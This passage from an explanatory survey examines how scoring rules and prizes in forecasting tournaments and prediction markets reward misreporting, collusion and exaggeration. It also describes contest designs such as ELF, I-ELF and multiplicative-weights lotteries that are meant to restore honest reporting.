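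Sempere and Lawsen offer some evidence for the critics. One of the two, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, judged that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd's forecast. These findings are damaging if the leaderboard is meant to show who forecasts well. But Aguirre was mainly defending the quality of the crowd's forecast, and copying does little harm to that quality in the short run. His argument is weaker against people who enter random numbers, since careless forecasters need not be strategic. In late 2023 Metaculus replaced the points with two separate scores, the peer score and a Baseline score that rewards answering many questions. Copying still earns Baseline points, because the crowd usually does better than a guess of 50%.

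### Keeping evidence back and spreading false evidence

Under a relative score, a forecaster who explains a good forecast loses points by helping rivals improve theirs. Sempere and Lawsen counted how often each of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus's leaderboard had commented on the questions they forecast. One commented on 60% of them, but half of the ten commented on 6% or fewer. These figures alone are weak evidence that relative scoring discourages sharing, because comments take time to write and there is no comparison group of forecasters who had nothing to lose by sharing. More direct evidence comes from a top-ten forecaster who told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." The organisers of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress required at least three comments from each participant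 after the first round.

The Cultivate Labs developer agreed that people have a reason to withhold their evidence, but saw their publicly visible probabilities as a safeguard. A forecaster who posts a misleading argument and then forecasts the opposite reveals the deception. When someone with a good record forecasts 100% without explanation, others can also infer that this person probably knows something. But they can't tell what it is, so they can't check it or combine it with what they know themselves.

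Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding forecasters partly for the crowd's accuracy, so that they benefit from sharing evidence. But if the crowd's average includes a forecaster's own report, they can gain by misreporting, as they can with a benchmark that includes their own report. Suppose five forecasters each get a penalty equal to their own Brier score plus that of the crowd's average. If the other four average 50%, someone who believes 80% does best by reporting about 85%, because this raises the average. Leaving each forecaster's own report out of the average they are rewarded for would remove this incentive and still reward them for informing the others.

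False evidence has already moved a prediction market. In July 2017, Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, by 30% to 26%. According to a FiveThirtyEight article that Sempere and Lawsen quote, PredictIt shares that paid out if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and finished the day at 70. Someone who knew the poll was fake could have bought at 63 cents and made 11% by the evening. It is less clear whether anybody planned this. A political scientist who looked into the case thought trolling was the main motive, and someone speaking for Delphi Analytica denied any intention to move the market. Another fake pollster, CSP Polling, kept issuing polls after FiveThirtyEight exposed it. Sempere and Lawsen did not think misleading information was an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but suspected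 this was because the contests were still small.

Puppet accounts are another source of false forecasts. In the earlier example with a single rival, one puppet added about 155 points. With 49 honest rivals, the same puppet would add only about six, and each rival would gain a similar amount. The attack therefore adds the most points on questions that few competitors have answered, as Sempere and Lawsen point out.

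### Misleading first and correcting later

Making probabilities visible does not prevent deception when forecasters misreport the probabilities themselves. The clearest analysis of this problem concerns market scoring rules, which Robin Hanson introduced in 2003. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes how they work. There is one public forecast, which each trader may replace with a new one. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader who can act only once should be honest, because the old forecast is already fixed, but one who can come back later may do better by waiting or lying.

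A trader gains by waiting when her information will be worth more after others have revealed theirs. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) considers a market with the log score in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice can hold information back but not lie, she only has to compare how much her information improves the forecast, on average, before and after Bob reveals his. Suppose the event is that two fair coins both land heads, and each trader has seen one of them. With log scores multiplied by 100, Alice's coin earns her an average of 21.6 points if she reveals it at once and 34.7 if she waits for Bob, so she should wait. Suppose instead that the event has a 50% chance and each trader has a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. The clues partly repeat each other, so Alice's is worth 19.3 points before Bob reveals his but only 12.6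 afterwards, and she should reveal it at once. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls the outcome when traders hurry in this way an "all-rush" equilibrium, in which each trader reports truthfully before the next newcomer can trade.

Lying can raise a forecaster's score far more than waiting. Suppose two coins each land heads 60% of the time, the event is that they match, and the score is the negative Brier score. The market starts at the correct probability of 52%. Alice has seen one coin land heads, so she believes the probability is 60%. If she reports this, she gains 0.0064 on average. Bob, who has seen the other coin, then works out what she saw and gains the rest of the available score.

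If she instead reports 40%, which is what she would have believed after seeing tails, she loses 0.0336 on average. But if Bob trusts her, he concludes that her coin shows tails. He then reports 0% if his own coin shows heads and 100% if it shows tails, and he is completely wrong either way. Alice can infer his coin from his report, so she corrects the forecast and earns a full point, for a total of about 0.97.

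Bob would soon come to expect lies and hedge, so Alice would gain less. But honesty is still not stable here, because Alice does better by lying whenever Bob trusts her. Chen and colleagues proved the general result in 2010, and *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains it in terms of how the traders' signals are related. If the signals are independent of each other, like the coins, truthful trading is not an equilibrium and bluffing can be profitable. Bluffing is not profitable if the signals are independent once the outcome is given, like the two clues.

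It is harder to establish how often real traders bluff. Dimitrov and Sami (2008), in *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets*, called the empirical results inconclusive. Sami told The University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, that bluffing could be profitable "quite widely" (*Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*), but this is a judgement about incentives, not a count of cases. Dimitrov and Sami's remedy is to charge traders for later trades, so that a correction earns less than an honest early report. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for honest trading in such markets, and consider them difficult to satisfy in practice. They design markets that work without these conditions, but the operator could lose more in the worst case.

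Copiers make bluffing attractive on forecasting platforms too. Suppose a question is certain to stay open for 100 days, and a rival copies the first day's forecast and never returns. A forecaster who believes 80% could post 40% for one day and then switch to 80%. If the reward is the rival's Brier score minus the forecaster's own, averaged over the 100 days, the forecaster would expect to earn 0.158. An honest first forecast would earn nothing, because the rival would have copied the 80%.

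### Agreeing on a common report

Chun and Shachter found that forecasters who agree on a common report can guarantee themselves a profit, and a range of common reports will do this. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%, and each receives a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. If all three say 60%, their total reward is 0.14 higher than if they reported honestly, whether or not it rains. Any common report between 54.6% and 63.7% also guarantees a profit, so an outsider who sees the reports cannot infer what the experts believed.

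Under relative scoring, a larger group that agrees on a common report has more disagreement among its members to exploit but fewer outsiders to gain from. For a large field with equal stakes, Chun and Shachter find that half of the players is the most profitable size. They also point out that such a group gives a false appearance of consensus, which harms anyone who wants to know how much the experts disagreed. The harm is smaller if the organiser uses only the average forecast and rewards people with the Brier score, because the group's best common report is then the average of its members' forecasts.

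Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper reward could rule out such profits. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues proposed a scheme that does so if nobody may report a probability too near 0 or 1. Neyman and Roughgarden explain that its payments grow exponentially as the permitted range widens. Scaling the payments down leaves almost no reward for honesty over most of that range.

Neyman and Roughgarden then found a scheme that works for all reports. For a yes-or-no question with n forecasters, one version of it, up to scaling and a constant, is

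$$\text{reward}_i=(n-1)^2(a_i-x)^2-(p_i-x)^2-c\,A_i,$$

where aᵢ is the average of the others' reports, Aᵢ is the probability which that average gives to the actual outcome, and c is any positive number. Only the middle term contains the forecaster's own report, so honesty remains the best strategy. To see how the scheme stops collusion, take three forecasters at 20%, 80% and 50%, and let the first two both switch to 50%. If the event happens, their own Brier penalties fall from 0.68 to 0.50, a gain of 0.18. But each of them is also part of the other's benchmark. The penalties of the two benchmarks fall from 0.545 to 0.500, and multiplying that 0.045 by (3 − 1)² gives a loss of 0.18, which cancels the gain exactly. In general, a group's total reward depends only on the average of its reports, and the last term ensures that any change in this average costs the group something under at least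 one outcome.

The scheme would be hard to use in a large contest. With 100 forecasters, it multiplies the benchmark by 99², or 9,801. If the event happens and the others' average moves from 60% to 61%, a forecaster's reward changes by about 77, while the forecaster's own accuracy can change it by at most 1. The result also covers only agreements that guarantee the group a profit. Neyman and Roughgarden treat agreements where every member expects the group to profit, but without a guarantee, as a separate problem.

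## Prizes and rankings that reward exaggeration

Most organisers rank forecasters and give prizes to those at the top instead of paying each one in proportion to their score. Witkowski and colleagues think this makes sense because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. They doubt that Netflix's contest to predict how users would rate films would have made the news without its $1 million prize.

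A prize for the best score changes what a contestant should report. With two contestants and one question, whoever reports the higher probability wins if the event happens, and the other wins if it doesn't. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believes 80% and faces an honest rival at 90% therefore raises the chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting anything above 90%. Only the order of the reports matters, so exaggerating further doesn't reduce that chance. But if the forecaster reports 95%, the rival can report 96%, and so on until both report 100% and each wins half the time. Neither can then gain by reporting less, because the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which both think unlikely.

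Adding questions does not always reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues describe a contest of any length in which everybody reports 50% on every question but the last, so the last question decides the winner. On that question, a forecaster believes 80% and the rivals' reports all lie between 80% and 90%. The forecaster again wins 20% of the time by reporting honestly and 80% of the time by reporting 100%. The example is contrived, since real contestants disagree about more than one question.

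### Caring about both score and rank

Most forecasters probably care about accuracy as well as winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler model two forecasters whose reward combines a proper score with a bonus, such as a prize or reputation, for outperforming the other. They find that each forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

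A simple version shows the size of the effect. Let the reward be 1 minus the Brier score, plus a bonus B for beating the rival. Suppose the rival is equally likely to report any probability, whatever the outcome. A report of p then wins the bonus with probability p if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2+B\,[\,qp+(1-q)(1-p)\,],$$

which is highest at p = q + B(q − ½). With a bonus of 0.2, someone who believes 80% should report 86%, and someone who believes 50% should report 50%.

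A well-informed rival makes the exaggeration worse. If the event is going to happen, such a rival will probably report a high number, and beating it takes a higher one. Suppose the rival is honest and calibrated, still reports each probability equally often overall, and has evidence that is independent of the forecaster's once the outcome is given. The best report then becomes

$$p=\tfrac12+\frac{1+B}{1-B}\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big),$$

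and the same bonus of 0.2 moves a belief of 80% to 95%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler also study what happens when both forecasters care about winning. Honest reporting is then not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one forecaster could gain by misreporting while the other stayed honest. A calibrated forecaster will look overconfident, because in the last example the events reported at 95% happen only 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who understands the incentives can correct for this by reading 95% as 80%. But with the same bonus, every belief above 83% leads to a report of 100%, so a reader cannot tell those beliefs apart.

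### Crowded contests

In a larger field, a contestant also has to avoid making the same gamble as everyone else. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses contests where everybody has the same information and only the most accurate entry wins. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has an 80% chance. If eight say 100% and two say 0%, each has a 10% chance of winning. Switching from 0% to 100% would lower a forecaster's chance to 8.9%, and switching from 100% to 0% would lower it to 6.7%, so nobody gains by switching. A forecaster who honestly said 80% could never win, because whether or not the event happened, somebody else would have predicted that outcome with certainty.

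Frongillo and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. If the number of forecasters exceeds 1 divided by the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes, every equilibrium without random choices consists entirely of 0% and 100% reports. As the field grows, the share of contestants backing each combination approaches its true probability. An outsider could therefore recover the 80% by averaging all the reports, but would learn little from the winner's report.

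Contestants in a one-off contest cannot divide the outcomes among themselves, so it may be more realistic to assume that each chooses at random. With ten forecasters, each would then report 100% with a probability of about 83%, slightly higher than the probability of the event itself. These results apply to crowded contests with few questions. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible combinations of outcomes, so with 20 questions the theorem requires more than a million contestants.

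Professional forecasters compete for attention in a similar way. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) observes that the most accurate forecaster gets a disproportionate share of it, which can encourage others to exaggerate in the hope of standing out. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) finds that forecasts in a winner-take-all contest differ too much from each other. But it also finds that forecasters who want a reputation for being well informed, and whom the market expects to be honest, cautiously shade their forecasts towards what people expected beforehand.

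### Whether longer contests solve the problem

The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be the most accurate forecaster, even when nobody misreports on purpose. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) considers tournaments with about 100 questions, where the more accurate of any two contestants will probably score better. But in simulations with many contestants, the winner is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best forecasters. If the field includes very accurate forecasters, the winner will probably not be among the most accurate.

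Exaggerating can improve an accurate forecaster's chance of winning a contest because accurate forecasters have steadier scores, while someone in a large field of worse ones is likely to get lucky. Suppose all 100 events are fair coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a total Brier penalty of 25. Thirty rivals say 40% or 60% at random, for an expected penalty of 26. Each rival has a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so the chance that none of them does is about 1%. If the perfect forecaster guessed the same way, they would win one contest in 31, or about 3%. With 900 questions instead of 100, they would win about 96% of the time by reporting honestly.

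Longer contests therefore help to identify the best forecaster. Aldous also wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) calls this view folklore and shows that it fails when one forecaster is far ahead, because the leader gains by shifting their forecasts towards the others'.

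Suppose the leader knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while a single rival always says 50%. If the leader reports honestly, its Brier penalty is 0.81 when the less likely outcome occurs (an upset) and 0.01 otherwise, while the rival's is always 0.25. The leader then wins if fewer than 30% of the results are upsets. If it reports 30% and 70% instead, it wins if fewer than 40% are. Over ten questions, with ties split evenly, this hedge raises the leader's chance of winning from 95.9% to 99.3%, but worsens its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13 per question.

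Monroe and colleagues prove that in contests of this kind, however long, no equilibrium is close to honest if the leader's advantage is large enough. The best hedge does not shrink as the contest gets longer, but the benefit of hedging almost disappears. With 100 questions, the honest leader in the example would lose less than once in ten million contests.

Their positive result applies to two forecasters of similar ability who are unsure what the other will report. Each forecaster's chance of winning is then close to a linear function of their score on any single question, and if it were exactly linear, honest reporting would be optimal. The largest misreport on any question is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so it falls by about half when there are sixteen times as many questions.

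This works only while both forecasters have a realistic chance of winning. In a very long contest, even a small difference in skill would put one far ahead. With several good forecasters, each must beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect that to bring back exaggeration. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to misreport.

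A prize for passing a threshold can encourage both hedging and exaggeration. Good Judgment Open, for instance, recruits "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of its users. Two contestants might each have one question left and believe the event is 70% likely. The first needs a Brier penalty of at most 0.04, so an honest report always fails, while a report of 80% succeeds if the event happens. The second needs a penalty of at most 0.30. An honest report succeeds 70% of the time, but a report of 50% always succeeds because its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens.

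### Simulations and real contests

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which one contestant knew the exact distribution each numerical answer would be drawn from. With five questions, 30 rivals and Metaculus's scoring rule, this contestant finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly. Optimally distorting the forecast on one question raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

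Luck mattered more than strategy in this simulation. A contestant no better than the rest would finish in the top three 9.7% of the time, so perfect knowledge added less than four percentage points. The gains from distortion are somewhat uncertain, because Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 simulations for each setting and reported the best setting they found, which tends to overstate the benefit. The improvement from distorting one question is too large to be due to chance alone, but the further increase from 16.2% to 17.3% could be.

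Evidence from real contests consists mostly of winners' own accounts. Landgraf estimated that optimising his Kaggle entry for a prize raised his chance of winning one from 15% to 25%. This suggests a stronger incentive than in Sempere and Lawsen's simulation, even though his contest had many more questions. But the estimate depends on his own models, and interviews with winners leave out people who took similar risks and lost.

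The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), described the same approach of trying to maximise the chance of winning, not the chance that each answer was right. The winner's rule of thumb was to divide the probability that a set of predictions was accurate by the number of competitors with similar predictions. The ten forecasters in the earlier example face the same calculation when they choose between 0% and 100%.

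Paleka and colleagues also explain that a contest with many questions can still reward gambling, because many of the outcomes may depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win, and every question has a 90% chance of a "yes" if the first wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a penalty of 0.25 per question. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 90% on every question and gets an average penalty of about 0.09 if that guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. Averaged over both election results, the gambler's penalty is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster about half the time, however many questions depend on the election.

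The same problem affects benchmarks that rank AI models. A model could come first because it was overconfident and happened to be right, even if nobody designed it to gamble. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models behave this way, since the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. The researchers recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result.

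### Prizes proportional to the squared score

Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Someone with twice the total gets four times the money, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus squares the scores to encourage people to forecast early and on every question. It calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

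The square rewards variance, but the effect becomes small when a forecaster expects a large total. Write s for the peer score on one question and T for the total from all the others. If the two are independent and M is the expected value of T, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(T+s)^2]=\mathbb{E}[T^2]+2M\,\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathbb{E}[s^2].$$

A report on this question does not affect the first term, and honesty maximises the second if M is positive. The third rewards any score far from zero, good or bad. Let L₁ be the forecaster's lead over the average rival's log score if the event happens, and L₀ the lead if it does not. Setting the derivative to zero gives

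$$p=\frac{w_1q}{w_1q+w_0(1-q)},\qquad w_1=M+100L_1,\quad w_0=M+100L_0.$$

This is the formula for outcome-dependent weights, except that here the weights also depend slightly on the report. When M is large, the distortion is approximately

$$p-q\approx\frac{100\,q(1-q)(L_1-L_0)}{M}.$$

For a forecaster who believes 80%, with rivals at 60%, the leads are 0.288 and −0.693. If M is 1,000, which could come from averaging +10 on a hundred questions, the formula gives a distortion of about 1.6 percentage points. Solving the equation exactly gives a best report of 81.7%. Reporting this instead of 80% raises the expected squared total by less than 0.02%, a negligible gain.

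The distortion moves reports away from the rivals' reports, which can make them less certain. If the rivals say 95%, the same forecaster, who believes 80%, should report about 77.5%. If the rivals also say 80%, the approximate distortion is zero.

Metaculus's condition that the questions be independent matters. Suppose the expected total from the other questions is 1,040 if this event happens and 840 if it doesn't. The average is still 1,000, but the best report rises to about 85%. Metaculus typically reduces the weight of highly correlated questions, which limits the problem. The calculation also ignores the division by everybody's squared totals, which can differ between outcomes and distort the best report further.

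"Essentially proper" fairly describes the incentives for the leaders of a long tournament, but less so for everyone else. Peer scores add up to zero, so the average contestant's total is zero. Suppose a forecaster has a total of 100 with one question left, and believes the event is 80% likely while rivals say 60%. An honest report gives an expected squared total, which determines the prize, of about 13,450. The most extreme report Metaculus allows, 99.9%, gives about 18,240, because negative totals count as zero. If the event doesn't happen, the extreme report loses the forecaster the whole prize, but it makes no difference how far below zero the total falls. Metaculus's $50 minimum payment, which applies to tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, gives people with small expected prizes another reason to take risks.

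### The older exponential rule

The formula that Metaculus used before March 2024 encouraged extreme reports more strongly. A contestant's share of the prizes was proportional to their "take":

$$\text{take}=\text{coverage}\times e^{\text{score}}.$$

Metaculus averaged the Relative score over time for each question, then added the averages across questions. It used base-2 logarithms until April 2022 and natural logarithms afterwards. The change altered the displayed scores but not the prizes, because raising 2 to a number's base-2 logarithm and raising e to its natural logarithm both give back the original number.

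That cancellation also undermines honesty. If a forecast stays at p for as long as a question is open, and the median stays at m, the question multiplies the take by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Because the exponential has undone the logarithm, the expected take is a straight line in p, as with the improper score in the die example, and it is highest at one end of the permitted range. Anyone who believes the event's probability is higher than the median would maximise their expected take by reporting 99.9%.

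Metaculus based the rule on Kelly betting and called it incentive compatible. That is true for forecasters who want to maximise the expected logarithm of their prize money, but not necessarily for those who want the most prize money on average.

Adding questions does not dilute the incentive as it does under the squared rule, because each question multiplies the take from the rest. The size of the prize pool limits the incentive, since nobody can win more than the whole pool. The table shows a contestant who forecasts ten independent events and believes that each has an 80% chance. Thirty rivals each forecast 60% for every event, which gives each of them a take of 1.

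| Report on every question | Take if all ten events happen | Take if eight happen | Expected share of the prize pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17.8 | 2.5 | 11.9% |
| 90% | 57.7 | 1.6 | 15.3% |
| 99.9% | 163.7 | 0.0004 | 9.3% |

Reporting 90% raises the expected prize by more than a quarter. Reporting 99.9% is too extreme, because it earns a large prize only if all ten events happen, which has an 11% chance, and even then the prize cannot exceed the pool.

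Averaging scores over time weakens the incentive to exaggerate in forecasts that stand only briefly. If a forecast of p stands for half of a question's life and the forecaster matches the median m for the other half, the question multiplies the take by only the square root of p/m if the answer is yes, or of (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it is no. On a single question in a large pool, a forecaster who believes 80% against a median of 60% then does best to report about 91%, rather than the 99.9% that would be best if the forecast stood throughout.

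### When gamed forecasts make a better average

Exaggeration by individuals can improve the crowd's forecast. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues analyse a contest to predict a quantity, with a prize for the closest forecast. Each contestant has one piece of shared information and one piece of private information. In equilibrium, contestants exaggerate their private information, and the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest forecasts would be.

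Honest forecasters all rely on the same shared information, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove its error. Suppose each of ten forecasters sees a shared estimate and a private one, both with an error variance of 1 and all with independent errors. Honest forecasters weight the two estimates equally, and the average of their ten forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.275. If they all give the private estimate three-quarters of the weight instead, each forecaster's expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but that of the average falls to 0.119.

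This benefit depends on what contestants exaggerate. In the contests that Frongillo and colleagues study, nobody has private information, so exaggeration cannot bring more of it into the average. Suppose 100 contestants all believe an event is 80% likely, and each independently reports 100% with probability 80% and 0% otherwise. Their average report will typically miss 80% by about four percentage points, whereas honest reports would average exactly 80%.

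Even where gaming improves a simple average, an organiser may not need it. Witkowski and colleagues note that better ways of combining forecasts, including one that moves the average further from 50%, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. An organiser who collects honest forecasts can choose how far to move the average, instead of relying on however much exaggeration the prize encourages.

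## Contest rules that restore honest reporting

An organiser who wants both honest forecasts and a single prizewinner has to change the rule that picks the winner. A better scoring formula is not enough if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no such deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every alternative.

The proof works by counting the possible consequences of a report. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' forecasts held fixed, there are four: the forecaster wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. There are infinitely many probabilities to report, so at least two of them, say 70% and 80%, must have the same consequence. Someone who believes 70% therefore loses nothing by reporting 80%. With m questions there are 2^m combinations of outcomes, and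 the forecaster may win on any subset of them, so there are 2^(2^m) possible consequences. That number is still finite, so the argument covers contests with any number of questions.

The theorem rules out only contests in which honesty is strictly the best strategy whatever rivals report. A contest that gave the prize to the oldest entrant would give nobody a reason to lie, but it wouldn't reward careful forecasting. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, require only an honest equilibrium, and show that a deterministic contest can have one if the organiser scores forecasts against each event's true probability instead of its outcome. Organisers don't know the true probabilities, but the result suggests that exaggeration helps entrants win because outcomes are noisy.

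### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues instead let chance pick the winner. Their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF) first scores every forecaster with a proper rule whose values lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. If S_i is the score of forecaster i and there are n forecasters, it then gives forecaster i a winning chance of

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}S_j\right),$$

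and draws one winner using these chances. Everyone starts with an equal chance of 1/n. The bracket, which is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, moves that chance up or down.

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1, and each forecaster's chance of winning lies between 0 and 2/n. The brackets add up to zero across all forecasters, as peer scores do, so the chances add up to 1. Honest reporting is optimal for the same reason as under the peer score, even if some rivals already know the answer. A forecaster's attitude to risk makes no difference, because the only two results are winning and not winning.

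The table returns to the forecaster who believes 80% and faces an honest rival at 90%.

| Report | ELF winning chance if the event happens | ELF winning chance if it does not | Overall chance under ELF | Overall chance if the highest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% | 20% |
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 80% |

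Honest reporting is now the best strategy, but only by a small margin. With the Brier score, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the chance of winning by d²/n, where n is the number of entrants. In a contest with 100 entrants, misreporting by 20 percentage points lowers that chance by 0.04 of a percentage point.

ELF is just as weak at picking out the best forecaster. With n entrants, that forecaster always has a better chance of winning than anyone else, but never more than 2/n. Among 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster facing 99 with the lowest possible score would win 2% of the time, and one whose expected score was 0.05 above the others' average would win 1.05% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no honest rule picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF, provided that the rule treats entrants alike,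 responds smoothly to their reports and always gives the more accurate one a better chance of winning. They also show that no such rule can rank accuracy by the log score, because the log score's penalties have no limit.

With several questions, ELF averages each forecaster's winning chances across the questions and draws one winner. Honest reporting remains optimal even when the questions are related, but adding questions doesn't make the contest better at identifying the more skilled forecaster. In a 2018 example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters predict a long series of fair coin tosses. One says 50% every time and the other says 100%. The second forecaster wins 37.5% of the time, however many tosses there are.

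### One lottery per question

To make use of the extra questions, Witkowski and colleagues designed I-ELF, where the "I" stands for "independent". It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. (The 2018 paper called this version ELF, and some later papers still do.) In the coin example, the better forecaster has a 62.5% chance of winning each lottery, and would win most of 25 lotteries about 90% of the time and most of 101 lotteries about 99.5% of the time. I-ELF still picks the better forecaster less reliably than a contest for the highest score, which the same forecaster would win 99.3% of the time with only 25 questions.

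I-ELF rewards honesty because a forecaster can consider each lottery separately. Depending on how the other lotteries turn out, a lottery may not matter, or the forecaster may need to win it or need a close rival to lose it. The last two aims never conflict, because anything that raises the forecaster's own chance lowers all rivals' chances equally. The organiser can publish outcomes and forecasts during the contest, but should draw the lotteries only after everyone has finished forecasting. Otherwise, a forecaster who had fallen too far behind would have no reason to stay honest. Ranking everyone by the number of lotteries won also keeps honesty optimal if entrants always prefer a higher place, so the design can award several prizes.

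The argument requires what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. A forecaster may think that rivals are better informed, but must not believe that the outcome or the reports on one question give information about another. In their 2018 example, which violates this condition, two forecasters face many questions that will all have the same answer, with an 80% chance that it is "yes". If both report 80%, each has a 50% chance of winning the contest. If one reports 100% on every question instead, the exaggerator wins each lottery with a chance of 52% if the answer is "yes" and 32% if it is "no". With enough lotteries, a 52% chance in each makes winning a majority almost certain, so the exaggerator's overall chance of winning the contest approaches 80%. It is about 52% with 100 questions and 72% with 1,000. The randomness of the lotteries averages out but the uncertainty about the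 shared answer does not, so the contest again becomes one where the highest score wins.

An organiser who knows which questions are related can fix this by holding one lottery per group of related questions, averaging each forecaster's chance of winning over the questions in the group, as in ELF. Averaging rewards honest reporting however the questions in a group are correlated, and if the groups are independent of each other, the reasoning behind I-ELF applies to the groups.

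But no rule can recover the missing information about skill. Suppose one forecaster says 40% on every question, another says 60%, and one of them is giving the true probability. If all the questions have the same answer, a million questions are no more informative than one, so no rule can guarantee more than a 60% chance of picking the right forecaster.

### How many questions a contest needs

Witkowski and colleagues prove that I-ELF's probability of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of independent questions grows. With n forecasters, their guarantee requires on the order of n² questions. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to roughly n log n and shows that the dependence on n cannot be improved.

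A contest with one perfect forecaster, 99 hopeless ones and 100 questions shows why I-ELF needs so many questions. The perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each lottery, so it can expect two wins. Each hopeless forecaster can expect only one, but about eight of the 99 will have three or more. Frongillo and colleagues extend this limit to a class of honest contests that award one point per question at random.

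Their own proposal gives up exact honesty. It borrows a method called multiplicative weights from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which of several experts to follow. The rule adds up each forecaster's scores over all the questions and makes a single draw, with

$$\text{winning chance of }i=\frac{e^{\eta T_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta T_j}},$$

where T_i is the total score of forecaster i and η is a positive number that the organiser chooses. When η is close to zero, the contest is almost an even lottery. When η is large, the highest score almost always wins.

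A small η keeps forecasters nearly honest because one question can change a total by at most 1, and over that range the chance of winning rises almost in proportion to the score on the question. The slope may still differ slightly between outcomes. The best report then follows the formula for outcome-dependent weights, with a ratio of weights of at most e^(3η). If η is 0.0025, the ratio is at most 1.0075, which moves an honest 50% to no more than 50.2%. Frongillo and colleagues state a looser limit for all cases: any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

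The table gives the number of questions proven sufficient for a 95% chance of a good winner. A good winner is one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, where accuracy is 1 minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities.

| Design | Honesty | 100 forecasters | 442 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | Assumed, not rewarded | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Multiplicative weights | Approximate | 166,000 | 196,000 |
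| I-ELF | Exact for independent questions | 444,000 | 2.3 million |

These figures are upper limits from proofs, and real contests may need far fewer questions, but they show how differently the designs respond to a larger field. Going from 100 to 442 forecasters multiplies the I-ELF figure by five but raises the other two by less than a fifth. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed level of confidence, no rule can improve on the growth rate of multiplicative weights, even one given every forecaster's true beliefs. Their conclusion that nothing is lost to strategic behaviour holds for the growth rate, but the multiplicative-weights figures in the table are still about a hundred times those for a highest-score contest between honest forecasters.

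The 2017 Kaggle basketball contest had 442 entries and covered a 68-team knockout tournament, which has only 67 games. Frongillo and colleagues describe the contest as equivalent to 2,278 yes-or-no questions, but this is the number of possible pairings among the teams. With one lottery per game, a perfect forecaster facing 441 hopeless ones would have a 74% chance of winning none.

### Choosing between honesty and skill

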